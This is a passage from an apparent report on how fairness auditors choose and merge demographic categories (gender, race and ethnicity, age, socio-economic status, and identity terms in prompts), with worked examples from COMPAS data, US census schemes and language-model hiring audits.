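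Auditors whose data record gender as two values should name what they measured, such as "sex in the personnel file" or "gender as annotators perceived it". They should also report how many people they left out. Dropping those people without reporting it makes the data look complete, and assigning them to the nearest category adds errors to the results for women and men as well.

The defence is much weaker for prompt-based audits, because the auditor writes the categories. Adding a third gender for both people would have more than doubled the number of versions of each dispute that Sharma and colleagues needed. Si and colleagues' public scenarios give a gender only to the narrator, so a third version would have needed one more opening sentence, "I am non-binary".

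## Race and ethnicity: choosing and merging groups

Most audits of gender use the same two categories, but the categories for race and ethnicity vary from audit to audit. Each auditor decides which groups to count, what to do with people who belong to more than one, and whether to merge small groups or drop them. These decisions can make a disparity shrink, grow or disappear.

### Categories that change from country to country

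*Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness* (Mickel, 2024) distinguishes race from ethnicity, although people often use the terms interchangeably. Societies define racial groups mainly by physical features, such as skin colour, and ethnic groups by shared practices, such as language, religion and ritual. Biology doesn't determine who belongs to either kind of group, so the boundaries vary between societies.

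In the United States, "Black" usually covers people of African descent, including those with mixed ancestry. South Africans put people of mixed African ancestry in a separate group, "coloured". In Australia, "Black" refers to Aboriginal peoples, whom Americans wouldn't put in that category. Suppose a company tests its chatbot with Black users in all three countries and finds that it gives worse answers in only one. The chatbot may behave differently there, or the result may reflect differences in who counts as Black in each country.

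The features people use to judge race also vary by place. Skin colour plays a large part in how Americans classify each other, while Latin Americans also consider hair texture and facial features, so they may put two people with the same skin tone in different groups.

Some common categories include people of different races. "Hispanic" is a panethnic category, one that unites several ethnic groups, and it includes people whom Americans see as Black and others whom they see as white. Mickel points out that dark-skinned Hispanic people face anti-Black discrimination, some of it from other Hispanic people. If an audit allows only one category per person and records these people as Hispanic, its results for Black people won't include this discrimination. Researchers also disagree about where some nationalities belong, with some studies classing Filipinos as Asian and others as Hispanic.

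### The official American scheme

Most platform audits of race cover only the United States, where the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets an official list of racial and ethnic groups for all federal agencies. The list is in Statistical Policy Directive No. 15. The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) describes the directive's three versions.

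| Version | Groups | People with mixed ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, white; a separate category for Hispanic origin | One category, based on how their community saw them |
| 1997 | As before, but with Asian and Pacific Islander as two groups | May choose several races |
| 2024 | American Indian or Alaska Native, Asian, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern or North African, Pacific Islander, white, all in one question | May choose as many groups as apply |

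The 1977 rule classified people with mixed ancestry by how others perceived them. The 1997 version made self-identification the preferred method but still allowed observers to assign a category where that was more practical.

Under the 1997 version, people of Middle Eastern or North African (MENA) descent count as white by default (Data Foundation fact sheet). Many MENA and Hispanic people ticked "some other race" instead, so researchers couldn't tell which group they belonged to. The 2024 revision (Federal Register, 2024) makes MENA a category "separate and distinct from the White category". It also requires agencies to collect data on more detailed groups unless they obtain an exemption.

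The revision remains in force, but its future is doubtful. OMB (2025) moved the deadline for agencies to comply from March 2029 to September 2029, and OMB (2026) gave them until March 2027 to submit their plans. In May 2026 the Census Bureau announced that it would use the 1997 categories in the 2027 American Community Survey, a large annual survey. Only a month earlier, the Bureau had confirmed that it would use the new categories, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection on Race* (2026). An auditor comparing a system's output with that survey will therefore find no separate MENA category.

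The 2030 US census may not ask about race, which has appeared in every census since 1790. In September 2026 the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) proposed new limits on demographic questions, arguing that the count should be "colorblind". The Bureau could still ask about race in other surveys and take it from government records, but Contreras (2026), in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*, reports that it hasn't explained how it would produce detailed counts from these sources. The public had until 2 November to comment. The Bureau must send Congress its list of census topics by 1 April 2027, according to NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026).

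The proposal would particularly affect auditors who infer race. BISG estimates race from surname and address, and it uses data on how each racial group is distributed across neighbourhoods. The American Community Survey is less precise than the census for small areas because it reaches only a sample of households, while the census tries to reach all of them. The population benchmark now consists largely of self-identified categories, but it would depend more on recorded ones if the Bureau filled the gaps from government records.

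Changes to a questionnaire can also change official figures. The number of Americans reporting two or more races rose from 9 million (2.9%) in 2010 to 33.8 million (10.2%) in 2020. Contreras notes that the Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of this increase to better question design, coding and processing.

### Fourteen schemes in 24 papers

The federal directive doesn't bind independent researchers, who use many other lists of groups. Urman and colleagues found that 5 of the 17 platform audits of race used only two groups.

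*An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) examines 60 papers that discuss race, published at the fairness conference FAccT between 2018 and 2020. Of these, 24 named specific racial categories, using 14 schemes in total.

| Scheme | Papers (of 24) |
|---|---|
| Black, white | 11 |
| More than two races | 8 |
| White, non-white | 3 |
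| Black, non-Black | 2 |
| Skin tone in place of race | 2 |

(The numbers add up to more than 24 because some papers used several schemes.)

The eight papers that covered more than two races used nine different lists of groups. All nine lists included Black and white people, seven included Hispanic people and five included Asian people. None of the 24 papers used exactly the same categories as the US census.

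Four papers changed categories between analyses. One reported results for seven groups, then five, then two. The five-group list had no Asian or Hispanic category, and Abdu and colleagues couldn't tell whether those people had been moved to "Other" or excluded. Only one of the four papers explained why it changed categories. It had merged small groups to make its statistics more reliable.

Only 3 of the 24 papers reported how they handled multiracial people. One put them in a "mixed" category, one put them in "Other", and one excluded them. Auditors could also count multiracial people in every group they belong to, or only in the more disadvantaged one.

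How an auditor classifies multiracial people can change the result. Suppose a lender approves 70% of white applicants, 50% of 1,000 applicants who are only Asian, and 70% of 200 applicants who are both Asian and white. If the auditor excludes the last group, the gap between white and Asian applicants is 20 percentage points. If the auditor counts them as Asian, the Asian approval rate rises to 53.3% and the gap falls to 16.7 points. Both figures are correct, but readers need to know which rule the auditor used to interpret either one.

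Only nine of the 24 papers gave reasons for their categories, most often citing the available data, technical limits, earlier research or the setting of the study. One paper combined race and ethnicity because the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office stored them in a single field. Another paper in the wider collection had no demographic data, so it used the first binary column in its dataset as a stand-in for a sensitive attribute.

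One person coded all the papers. The papers came from the first three years of a single conference, and many propose methods instead of auditing a real system, so the counts are a better guide to early fairness research than to current audits.

### How groups disappear from the COMPAS data

Researchers often reduce a dataset's several racial groups to two before analysis. Simson and colleagues documented this in papers that used ProPublica's data on COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. The data sort people in Broward County, Florida, into six groups: African-American, Asian, Caucasian, Hispanic, Native American and Other.

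Simson and colleagues found 69 papers that used the data, of which 59 gave enough information to show how they had handled race.

| What the researchers did | Papers (of 59) |
|---|---|
| Dropped some groups | 38 |
| Merged some groups | 20 |
| Kept all six | 1 |

In 53 of the papers, only two groups remained. The most common choice was to keep the African-American and Caucasian defendants and delete everyone else. Only one paper, which kept all six groups, had a separate category for Asian or Native American people.

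These papers date from 2021 or earlier, but Simson and colleagues also checked some from 2023 and found that practices had largely stayed the same.

One reason researchers merge racial groups into two is that some fairness algorithms can't handle more. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky, 2022) examined 26 popular papers that proposed fairness algorithms and found that only 16 of the algorithms could handle an attribute with more than two values. Researchers who want to compare a new method with older ones therefore have to reduce race to two groups. IBM's AI Fairness 360, a free collection of such methods, uses "white" and "non-white".

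This constraint doesn't apply to most audits. An auditor who only wants to compare outcomes can calculate a rate for each of six groups as easily as for two.

### The arithmetic of merging

Merging replaces several rates with their average, weighted by the size of each group:

merged rate = (share of X × rate of X) + (share of Y × rate of Y) + …

Suppose a lender approves 60% of its white applicants. Its 500 Asian applicants belong to two subgroups, X and Y. The lender approves 65% of the 400 people in X and 40% of the 100 people in Y.

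merged Asian rate = (0.8 × 65%) + (0.2 × 40%) = 52% + 8% = 60%

The merged group's rate equals the white rate, so the audit finds no gap, even though people in group Y are 20 percentage points less likely to get a loan than white applicants. Dropping Y because it is too small would be even worse.

| Treatment of the data | Rates in the audit | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep X and Y separate | White 60%, X 65%, Y 40% | Y is 20 points behind white applicants |
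| Merge X and Y | White 60%, Asian 60% | No gap |
| Drop Y | White 60%, "Asian" 65% | Asian applicants are 5 points ahead |

The merged rate also depends on each subgroup's share of the applicants. In a city where X and Y each make up half of the Asian applicants, the same lender would have a merged rate of 52.5%, and a gap of 7.5 points would appear. Two auditors could therefore disagree about whether the lender discriminates against Asian people, even though its approval rate for each subgroup is the same in both cities.

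Mickel's work with the COMPAS data can be used to examine how merging groups affects real people. Mickel trained a simple statistical model to predict reoffending without using race as an input, then published its error rates for each group. These include the false positive rate, which is the share of people who didn't reoffend but were predicted to, out of everyone who didn't reoffend. Readers can also work out from the published percentages how many people each rate covers.

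| Group | People who didn't reoffend | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| African-American | 305 | 39.7% |
| Caucasian | 243 | 15.2% |
| Hispanic | 57 | 22.8% |
| Other | 41 | 24.4% |

(The other two groups contributed about six people between them, none of whom the model misjudged.)

Combining these figures shows what an auditor would report about this one model under three common schemes.

| Scheme | False positive rates | Gap |
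|---|---|---|
| Black, white | 39.7% and 15.2% | About 24 points |
| Black, non-Black | 39.7% and 17.3% | About 22 points |
| Non-white, white | 35.2% and 15.2% | 20 points |

All three schemes reveal a large disparity, so merging doesn't hide the main problem. But none shows the Hispanic rate of 22.8%. The first leaves Hispanic defendants out, the second averages them with a much larger white group, and the third with a much larger Black group. The non-white rate of 35.2% mostly reflects the Black rate, so it represents Hispanic defendants poorly.

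The Hispanic rate is based on only 13 errors among 57 people, so its difference from the white rate could be due to chance. An auditor who reported it separately would have to say so. Readers would still learn more than if the group were left out, because they would know that more data is needed to tell whether the two rates differ.

Mickel also retrained the model on different combinations of groups. Overall accuracy varied by less than one percentage point, while accuracy for Hispanic defendants ranged from 61.8% to 64.7%. Mickel takes this as evidence that the choice of categories affects how well a model works for particular groups. But the test set seems to have included only 102 Hispanic defendants, so the range reflects a difference of only three people. A model trained only on Black and white defendants was about as accurate for Hispanic defendants as a model trained on everyone,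 so in this example dropping groups harmed the audit more clearly than the predictions.

### When finer categories help

Splitting a broad category can reveal differences that its average hides, as it did for Mexican and Filipino faces in the image audits. Mickel cites a health study in which Chinese Americans had a higher life expectancy than Americans of South Indian descent, which a single average for "Asian" people would not show.

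Some broad categories have always grouped dissimilar people. Wang and colleagues trace "Asian Pacific Islander" to a late-1960s effort, inspired by the Black civil rights movement, to unite separate communities. The category includes Japanese, Hmong, Cambodian and Hawaiian people, among many others. People may form such a coalition because they face similar hardships, even if they have little else in common, so a label that works well for a political campaign may be a poor choice for an audit.

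Wang and colleagues tested whether finer labels also help when developers train a model. They used five datasets from a US Census Bureau survey of California, with tasks such as predicting a person's income or whether their commute takes more than 20 minutes. They trained a standard model and five fairness algorithms on the same people each time, but labelled the Asian and Pacific Islander group at three levels of detail.

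Finer labels did not always help. Different algorithms worked best with different levels of detail, and the best level for a given algorithm was hard to predict. More detail can help an algorithm learn patterns specific to a subgroup, but it also leaves fewer examples of each subgroup.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless recommend evaluating a model on as many groups as are known. A developer could train a model with one "Asian" label because that gives the best results, then check its performance separately for Hmong and Japanese people. An audit can use finer categories than the system it examines if someone has recorded them.

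Finer categories make large gaps more likely to appear by chance. Wang and colleagues measure unfairness as the largest difference between any two groups. A merged group's rate always lies between the rates of its subgroups, so splitting a category can widen this difference but never reduce it. In the lending example, the largest gap grows from 0 to 25 points when the auditor separates X from Y.

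When groups are small, some of that increase may be noise. If Y had only 20 applicants and the lender approved 8 of them, the rate would still be 40%, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about 22% to 61%. The auditor couldn't rule out that Y and white applicants had the same chance of a loan. Reporting each subgroup's size and margin of error is therefore better than comparing the largest gap in a detailed audit with the largest gap in a coarse one.

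### Is race a trait that a person has?

To calculate any of these rates, an auditor has to record a race for each person. Critics of fairness research, including Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes, object to this because, as Abdu and colleagues summarise the criticism, race is a system of relations between groups rather than a property of an individual. Governments, courts and scientists helped create the categories, and institutions advantage or disadvantage people according to the category they belong to.

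Critics including Alex Hanna and colleagues also object that researchers borrow categories from American anti-discrimination law without asking whether those categories fit the case being studied. Abdu and colleagues found that 27 of the 60 papers they examined described race in terms of legal protection, while only about 4 treated it as a matter of personal identity.

The criticism creates a particular problem for tests of whether a system would have made the same decision about someone of another race, because the auditor has to decide what else about that person would be different. Suppose a Black applicant lives in a poor neighbourhood because earlier generations of her family couldn't buy a house elsewhere, and a bank rejects her. If the auditor changes only her recorded race, the bank's software may give the same answer, and the test will miss the effect of her address. If the auditor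 also changes her address, schooling and savings, the two applicants will differ in so many ways that it is unclear what the test measures.

Paired tests with names avoid part of this problem, because the auditor can limit the conclusion to how a system responds to a name. Audits that compare real groups can show that Black applicants get fewer loans, but the auditor must still decide whether to adjust for income or address. That decision depends on whether the auditor regards differences in income and address as separate from race or as part of how racial inequality works. Reporting the gap before and after adjustment shows readers how much the decision changes the result.

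Abandoning racial categories would not solve any of these problems. Nobody could have shown that COMPAS made more errors against Black defendants without a record of defendants' race. Mickel, citing Hanna and colleagues, notes that nobody knows how the defendants got their racial labels, and that one police department may record the same person's race differently at different times. But flawed labels can still reveal a large gap, as the false positive rates above show.

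Researchers also use census answers about race to measure discrimination and wealth gaps (ABC News, *Under Trump, census eyes sweeping plan to omit immigrants, race data*, 2026). A "colorblind" census would therefore make both harder to detect.

The criticism is therefore more persuasive as a limit on what auditors may conclude than as a reason to stop counting. The data can support a claim about "defendants whom the authorities recorded as Black", whereas "Black defendants" suggests that everyone agrees on who belongs to that group. The longer wording also reminds readers that the record-keepers may have influenced the result.

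### A documentation sheet for racial categories

Mickel proposes that researchers publish a form, called a CIRCSheet, with every dataset or model that uses racial or ethnic categories. The form has 25 questions in five parts.

| Part | Example of what it asks |
|---|---|
| Categories | Which categories did the researchers use, and why? |
| Racialization (how people come to have a racial category) | Did individuals choose their own category, or did someone else? |
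| Cultural context | Will anyone use the data in a country where the categories mean something else? |
| Multiracial and panethnic people | Can a person have more than one category? |
| The researchers' own knowledge | How familiar are they with the society they are studying? |

Mickel filled in a sheet for the COMPAS data, and many of the answers were "unclear". The dataset includes no explanation of why it has these six categories or who assigned them. "Hispanic" is listed as a race, but outsiders can't tell when a Black Hispanic defendant would be counted as Hispanic and when as African-American. People of Middle Eastern descent are probably in the Caucasian group and Pacific Islanders in "Other", so researchers can't use the data to tell whether COMPAS was biased against either group. Dozens of researchers used the dataset without settling these questions.

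A sheet for an advertising audit would be easier to complete. Ali and colleagues, who tested Facebook's ad delivery, could write that they used two categories, Black and white, that North Carolina voters had chosen their own category, and that the study excluded voters with any other label. A reader in Brazil or Australia would then see that the categories might not transfer to their countries.

Mickel developed the form's 25 questions in conversation with scholars of Black studies, Latinx studies and sociology, but didn't test whether answering them leads researchers to choose better categories. The form also can't recover information that nobody collected, and it may be too long for researchers, who rarely justify their choice of categories.

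The form asks for explanations rather than results, so an auditor who merges groups should also publish the size and outcome rate of each original group. Readers could then undo the merger. If a group is so small that its figures might identify someone, the auditor can withhold its outcome rate but still state that the group existed and how the analysis treated it.

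## Age and socio-economic status: dividing a scale into groups

Age and socio-economic status vary by degree, unlike race, whose groups have no natural order. Nothing in the data marks where "young" ends and "old" begins, so an auditor who wants to compare groups has to choose cut points, the values at which one group stops and the next starts. This choice can create or remove a gap between the groups.

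### One employer, four answers

Suppose an employer receives equal numbers of applications from people in their twenties, thirties, forties, fifties and sixties. It selects 50% of those in their twenties, 60% of those in their thirties and forties, 50% of those in their fifties and 30% of those in their sixties. An auditor who wants only two groups could divide the applicants at age 30, 40, 50 or 60.

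| Cut point | Younger group selected | Older group selected | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 points | 1.00 |
| 40 | 55.0% | 46.7% | 8.3 points | 0.85 |
| 50 | 56.7% | 40.0% | 16.7 points | 0.71 |
| 60 | 55.0% | 30.0% | 25.0 points | 0.55 |

All four rows describe the same decisions. A cut at 30 hides the low rate for people in their sixties by averaging it with the high rates for people in their thirties and forties. An auditor who applied the American four-fifths threshold of 0.8 would clear the employer with a cut at 30 or 40 and flag it with a cut at 50 or 60.

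The gap also depends on the mix of applicants. If half as many people in their sixties applied, the gap at 40 would fall from 8.3 points to 5, even though the employer treated each age group as before. Leaving out some ages has a similar effect. An auditor who compared people in their twenties and thirties only with people in their fifties would also find a gap of 5 points.

Using age as a number avoids cut points, but fitting a straight line assumes that the selection rate changes by the same amount each decade. A line fitted to the five rates falls by 5 points per decade and predicts that the employer selects 60% of people in their twenties and 40% of those in their sixties. Both predictions are 10 points too high because the real rates rise before they fall.

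The simplest remedy is to publish the rate and size of each narrow age group, so readers can try any cut point. An auditor who needs two groups should choose the cut point before seeing the results and explain the choice. One defensible choice is 40, the age from which US federal law protects workers against age discrimination.

### Seven versions of one dataset

Fairness researchers have made these choices so differently that they sometimes can't compare their results. Simson and colleagues looked at nine papers that used Bank Marketing, a popular dataset about a Portuguese bank's telephone sales of long-term deposits. The usual task is to predict which customers will buy one. Most of the papers treated age as the protected attribute, but they split it into two groups in three different ways. One way was to put customers aged 25 to 60 in one group and everyone younger or older in the other.

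Counting the other choices too, the nine papers used seven versions of the data. Simson and colleagues trained 13 models on each version and ranked them separately by performance (F1) and by fairness, measured as the difference between the two groups' error rates. They then used rank correlation to check whether models that ranked high on one version also ranked high on another. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation.

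The performance rankings had an average correlation of 0.75, and the fairness rankings 0.04. In one comparison, the second-fairest model under one version was the second-least fair under another. A developer who used this dataset to pick the fairest model would therefore be choosing almost at random, unless the version suited their purpose.

The age cut alone cannot explain the 0.04, because the papers also used two different files of the data, and some protected job or marital status instead of age. A model can be fair by age and unfair by marital status. The 0.04 is therefore better evidence that "fair on Bank Marketing" means little without further details than it is evidence that moving an age boundary alone reorders models.

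### Age in pictures and job ads

Audits of online platforms nearly always record age in groups. The group boundaries varied among the 17 audits that Urman and colleagues found, all of which also covered gender. Only one audit, Araújo and colleagues' 2016 study of stereotypes about physical attractiveness, used age as a number.

Age groups of unequal width make results hard to interpret. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, compared the ages of women and men in nearly 1.4 million images and videos. For pictures from Google, human coders placed each face in one of seven groups: 0–11, 12–17, 18–24, 25–34, 35–54, 55–74, and 75 or over. The researchers numbered the groups from 1 to 7 and averaged the numbers. Women were on average 0.37 of a group younger than men. This difference can't be converted to a fixed number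 of years, because people aged 34 and 35 are a full group apart while people aged 35 and 54 are in the same group.

The main finding doesn't depend on that scale, because the team also used photographs of celebrities whose real ages were public. Women were on average 6.5 years younger than men in pictures from the film database IMDb and 5.35 years younger in those from Google. Census data show no clear age difference between men and women in the American workforce. Celebrities are a special case, since film studios may hire younger women, but the coders also judged women to be younger than men in pictures of ordinary occupations.

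These pictures can influence what people believe. In an experiment with 459 Americans, participants searched for a picture of an occupation and then guessed the average age of people who do it. Those who had picked a picture of a woman guessed 5.46 years lower than those who had picked one of a man for the same occupation.

Guilbeault and colleagues also asked GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, to write and then score résumés for 54 occupations. It made applicants with female names 1.6 years younger on average than those with male names. It gave older applicants higher scores, and the advantage of age was greater for men. The effect of age was small, about 0.04 points per year on a scale of 1 to 100 after adjustment for occupation and name, so a forty-year difference would add less than two points. Older applicants also usually have more experience, so the higher scores can't be attributed to age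 itself.

Employers have sometimes set the age range for a job ad themselves. ProPublica and the New York Times reported in 2017 that Verizon had aimed a recruitment ad on Facebook at people aged 25 to 36. An audit that divided people at 40 would have detected the bias towards younger people, but it would have put a 38-year-old, whom the ad excluded, in the favoured group. Platforms now forbid age targeting for job ads, so auditors look for age differences in ad delivery instead. They depend on the age ranges the platform reports, and a difference between those ranges doesn't settle the legal question, as the Dutch case against Meta showed.

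### Age in language models

Hiring tests of language models have mostly varied race and gender, but some now add age. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten models with downloadable weights on 76 occupations. Each prompt described a vacancy and two applicants, and the model chose which applicant to invite to an interview. The researchers changed one applicant's name to signal race and gender, and the graduation date to signal age, assuming that everyone graduates at 22.

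They tested a base version of each model, which has only learned to predict text, and a post-trained version, which has had further training to make it useful as an assistant. The post-trained versions were 3.6% less likely than the base versions to call back older applicants, and the shift went against older applicants in eight of the ten models. This figure measures the change between versions, so it doesn't show how strongly any finished model prefers younger applicants.

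The post-trained models also agreed with each other more, mainly because they had become better at judging skills and qualifications. As a result, the share of applicants rejected by every model rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. For post-trained models, that share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% depending on the applicant's race, gender and age, and Bone and colleagues attribute most of the inequality to age. An older applicant rejected by one employer's software can usually try another employer, but that helps little if all the software favors the same applicants.

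In this study "young" means 22 to 35 and "old" means 45 to 58. The researchers left out the ages in between so that applicants near the boundary wouldn't blur the comparison. This makes sense for detecting a bias, but it can't show at what age the bias begins. More seriously, none of the "old" applicants is over 58, although many people work well into their sixties, and the employer in the worked example treated those people worst. The study's occupations also usually require a bachelor's degree, so the results don't cover older manual workers.

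If an audit changes only the graduation date on a CV, a 55-year-old has the same skills and jobs as a 25-year-old, which may look like a slow career. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) signalled three age groups by shifting applicants' years of experience, but an employer may reasonably care about experience. Neither design isolates age completely, because age and experience nearly always increase together.

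Other tests never mention an age, so a model could interpret "old" as 50 or as 70. *BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models whether organisations benefit more from hiring younger workers than older ones, and then asked the reverse. All ten firmly rejected the claim that favoured younger workers. They did not endorse the reverse claim as firmly, but nine still leaned slightly towards older workers overall.

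*Unmasking Implicit Bias* (2025) assigned models "Old" and "Young" roles. In the "Old" role, Gemma-2-9B called the younger person "honey" and "kid". The published examples are those where the role changed the reply most, so they don't show how common such language is. *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) collected 61,200 responses to emotional pictures and found behaviour consistent with stereotypes of older adults. It advises against uncritically using models with assigned personas in place of real groups of people.

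Dividing age into more than two groups can reveal patterns that a split into "old" and "young" can't, but only if the auditor compares the groups with each other. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) used an overall test and found that the formality of messages three models wrote for different age groups varied significantly. This result shows only that the groups aren't all the same. Formality could rise steadily with age or jump at retirement, so the study also compared the groups in pairs.

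The models in *BiasLab* leaned towards older workers, while post-training moved Bone and colleagues' models away from them. The two studies used different models, but they also asked different questions. *BiasLab* asked about opinions, while Bone and colleagues asked for a choice between two people. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten audit tools, including *BiasLab*, on the same ten models, and their results suggest that the question matters a great deal.

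For gender, eight of the tools detected bias, but they disagreed on which models were the most biased. Agreement between their rankings was 0.07 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings), no better than chance. The researchers repeated the comparison for age with the eight tools that could handle it. These rankings seemed to agree, but the agreement disappeared once the researchers applied their own rules for which tools to include. A buyer can therefore learn from one age audit that a model has some kind of bias, but can't safely use the audit to choose between models.

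### Five measures of class

Unlike age, socio-economic status is measured on several scales, and a person can be high on one and low on another. Cercas Curry, Talat and Hovy (2024), in *Impoverished Language Technology*, describe income, education and occupation as the most widely used objective measures. Researchers who have none of these often use a person's neighbourhood instead. Researchers can also ask people to rate their own status, usually with the MacArthur scale, a picture of a ladder with the most privileged people in society at the top.

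These measures can diverge widely. Two hypothetical examples are a doctoral student who rents a room in a poor district and a self-employed plumber with a thriving business and a large house.

| Measure | Doctoral student | Plumber |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Low | High |
| Education | High | Low |
| Occupation, by prestige | High | Low |
| Neighbourhood | Poor | Rich |
| Self-placed class | Middle class | Working class |

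Suppose a recruitment tool prefers graduates, and most of its applicants resemble one of these two people. Measuring status by income would show that the tool favours the poor, while measuring it by education would show that it favours the privileged. Both findings would be correct for the measure used, but auditors would probably describe both as "socio-economic bias".

Each measure also needs its own cut points. The Great British Class Survey, which had more than 160,000 respondents, divided people into seven classes based on their money, social contacts and cultural activities. An audit with only "working class" and "middle class" would have to fit two of those seven, the "technical middle class" and "new affluent workers", into one or the other.

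Cercas Curry and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of a large archive of language technology research and found about 20 papers that dealt substantively with socio-economic status. Nine used income and five used education, sometimes together. Five referred to class itself, divided into two or three levels. One used restaurant prices as a stand-in for class.

Many of the papers measured socio-economic status by assigning each person the average for their county, region or country. A cleaner who rents a room in an expensive district then counts as rich. Such errors can make a real gap look smaller, much as wrong race labels do, and may also make a difference between places look like a difference between classes.

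The American Psychological Association recommends asking about education, income, occupation, family circumstances and self-placed status together. That takes at least four questions, some of which people find intrusive, whereas gender usually takes one. Cercas Curry and colleagues suggest the ladder as a minimum for researchers who can't ask them all. It is quick and less intrusive, but it measures how people see their own position, which is not information that a lender's or recruiter's software has.

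### What class audits have found

Some audits measure household income instead of a person's status. In 2019 Terrance de Vries and colleagues tested commercial object-recognition systems on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of everyday objects from households of known income around the world. The systems made more mistakes with objects from poorer homes. Soap, for example, may be a bar in one home and a pump bottle in another. Poor households in the collection are also concentrated in certain countries, so the result partly reflects which countries supplied the systems' training pictures. To separate the effect of income from that of country, an auditor would have to compare rich and poor homes within the same country.

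Speech and writing also signal class. In *Classist Tools*, Cercas Curry, Attanasio and colleagues (2024) labelled 95,000 lines of film dialogue by social class, ethnicity and regional variety. They found that language models, speech recognition and grammar correction worked less well for less privileged groups. The labels describe fictional characters, and a scriptwriter or an actor may exaggerate how a working-class person talks, so the gap for real speakers could be smaller. But the study tests whether a system understands people, which an audit of CVs can't do.

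The hiring audits of 2026 use different signals of class, and their results differ accordingly. Zhao and colleagues varied three cues separately: the applicant's hobbies, the prestige of their university and the prestige of their city. Hobbies were the sign of class, such as squash and rowing versus bingo and watching television for Americans. Committees of AI agents then discussed each applicant and voted.

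The committees hired graduates of top-tier and bottom-tier universities at rates only one or two percentage points apart, but the agents scored top-tier graduates 0.14 to 0.32 points higher when the rest of the CV was unchanged. The small difference in hiring is only partly reassuring, because these committees rejected few applicants. In a later experiment, the same kind of committee hired 92.5% of applicants before any attempt to reduce bias. A lower score seldom loses anyone an offer when nearly everyone is hired, but the same difference in scores could matter much more if an employer hired one applicant in twenty.

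Zhao and colleagues call the university, the city and the hobbies "proxies", details that can influence a judgement of ability without being direct evidence of it. The description fits hobbies best. An employer may learn something about an applicant's training from a university's reputation, and a city can suggest race as well as income, so a gap for either cue has more than one explanation. But audits don't all use hobbies as a sign of class. Vohra and Ravikiran varied a hobby or a neighbourhood as an irrelevant detail, to provide a neutral comparison for their test of race. Whether a hobby is neutral depends on which one the auditor picks, since swapping polo for darts is more likely to suggest a change of class than swapping chess for hiking.

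When auditors state class openly, models may favour working-class candidates. Guey and colleagues forced models to choose between equally qualified candidates, with no neutral option, and the models picked the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions (98%). Their freely written text still contained stereotypes. The models may have treated the forced choice as a test of fairness, or they may favour people who reached the same level with fewer advantages. Either way, the preference may not carry over to a CV that only implies class, for example by mentioning bingo and an unknown college.

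A degree is a weaker signal of class than an explicit class label. It is also a qualification, so an employer can often justify giving a lower rating to someone without one. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) states its result in its title. Rating white men without degrees below other people without degrees is much harder to justify, and that comparison concerns race and gender more than class.

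### Why wealth is usually an input

Developers who would never give a lending model an applicant's race routinely give it the applicant's income, because income helps predict whether someone can repay. Models also often have to predict wealth itself, for example when a government uses one to find the households that most need aid.

The law partly supports this treatment. Of the six human rights instruments that Simson and colleagues examined, five forbid discrimination on grounds such as property, fortune or economic status. The narrower rules they examined, on US lending and EU hiring, don't protect wealth as such, though US lending law does protect people who receive public assistance. A US lender may therefore reject an applicant for having too little income, but not because the income comes from public assistance.

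The common belief that people earn their wealth is not a good reason to avoid measuring how an algorithm treats poor people. A gap in outcomes between rich and poor applicants doesn't prove that a lender did anything wrong, but an auditor can ask a narrower question that accounts for the lender's interest in repayment.

Suppose 100 richer and 100 poorer people apply for a loan. Ninety of the richer applicants would repay it, and the lender approves 81 of them (90%). Sixty of the poorer applicants would repay it, and the lender approves 36 of them (60%). Among people who would have repaid, poorer applicants are 30 percentage points less likely to get a loan. Income may still be a useful predictor of repayment, but 24 of the 33 people wrongly rejected are poorer applicants. An outside auditor can rarely make this calculation with real data, because nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant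 would have repaid.

The argument from merit also doesn't apply to the family a person was born into. The same five human rights instruments protect "social origin", which an auditor could measure by asking what applicants' parents did for a living. A lender has no good reason to use parents' occupations as an input, so a gap between the children of cleaners and the children of lawyers with similar finances would be difficult to defend. Many systems also have nothing to do with repayment. If a speech recogniser misunderstands working-class callers, for example, their finances don't justify the errors.

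## Nationality, religion and sexuality: groups named in queries and prompts

Nationality, religion and sexuality rarely appear in the records that auditors can obtain, and nobody can reliably infer them from a face. Most auditors who study these attributes therefore use identity terms (words that directly name a group, such as "Muslim" or "bisexual") rather than real people, and examine how a search engine or language model handles those terms.

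### From a list of terms to a score

The auditor lists the terms, places each one in the same piece of text, and scores the output. The text usually takes one of four forms, shown here with invented examples.

| Form | Example | What the auditor scores |
|---|---|---|
| Search query | "Polish people" | The pages or pictures returned |
| Autocomplete stem | "Why are Polish people so" | The suggested ending |
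| Template sentence | "My Polish neighbour works as a" | The next words, or how probable the model finds them |
| Question | "A Polish man and a Danish man shared a flat. Who stole the money?" | The answer chosen |

Autocomplete audits began with search engines. *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious* (2021) collected suggestions from Google, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo for stems such as "Why are Asian parents so", which produced the ending "strict", and listed roughly 2,000 stereotypes about 274 groups. None of the three search engines suggested a stereotype about LGBTQ+ people. Google had switched off suggestions for groups that often attract hate speech, so missing suggestions may only mean that a filter is working. Auditors therefore need to count them separately from harmless suggestions.

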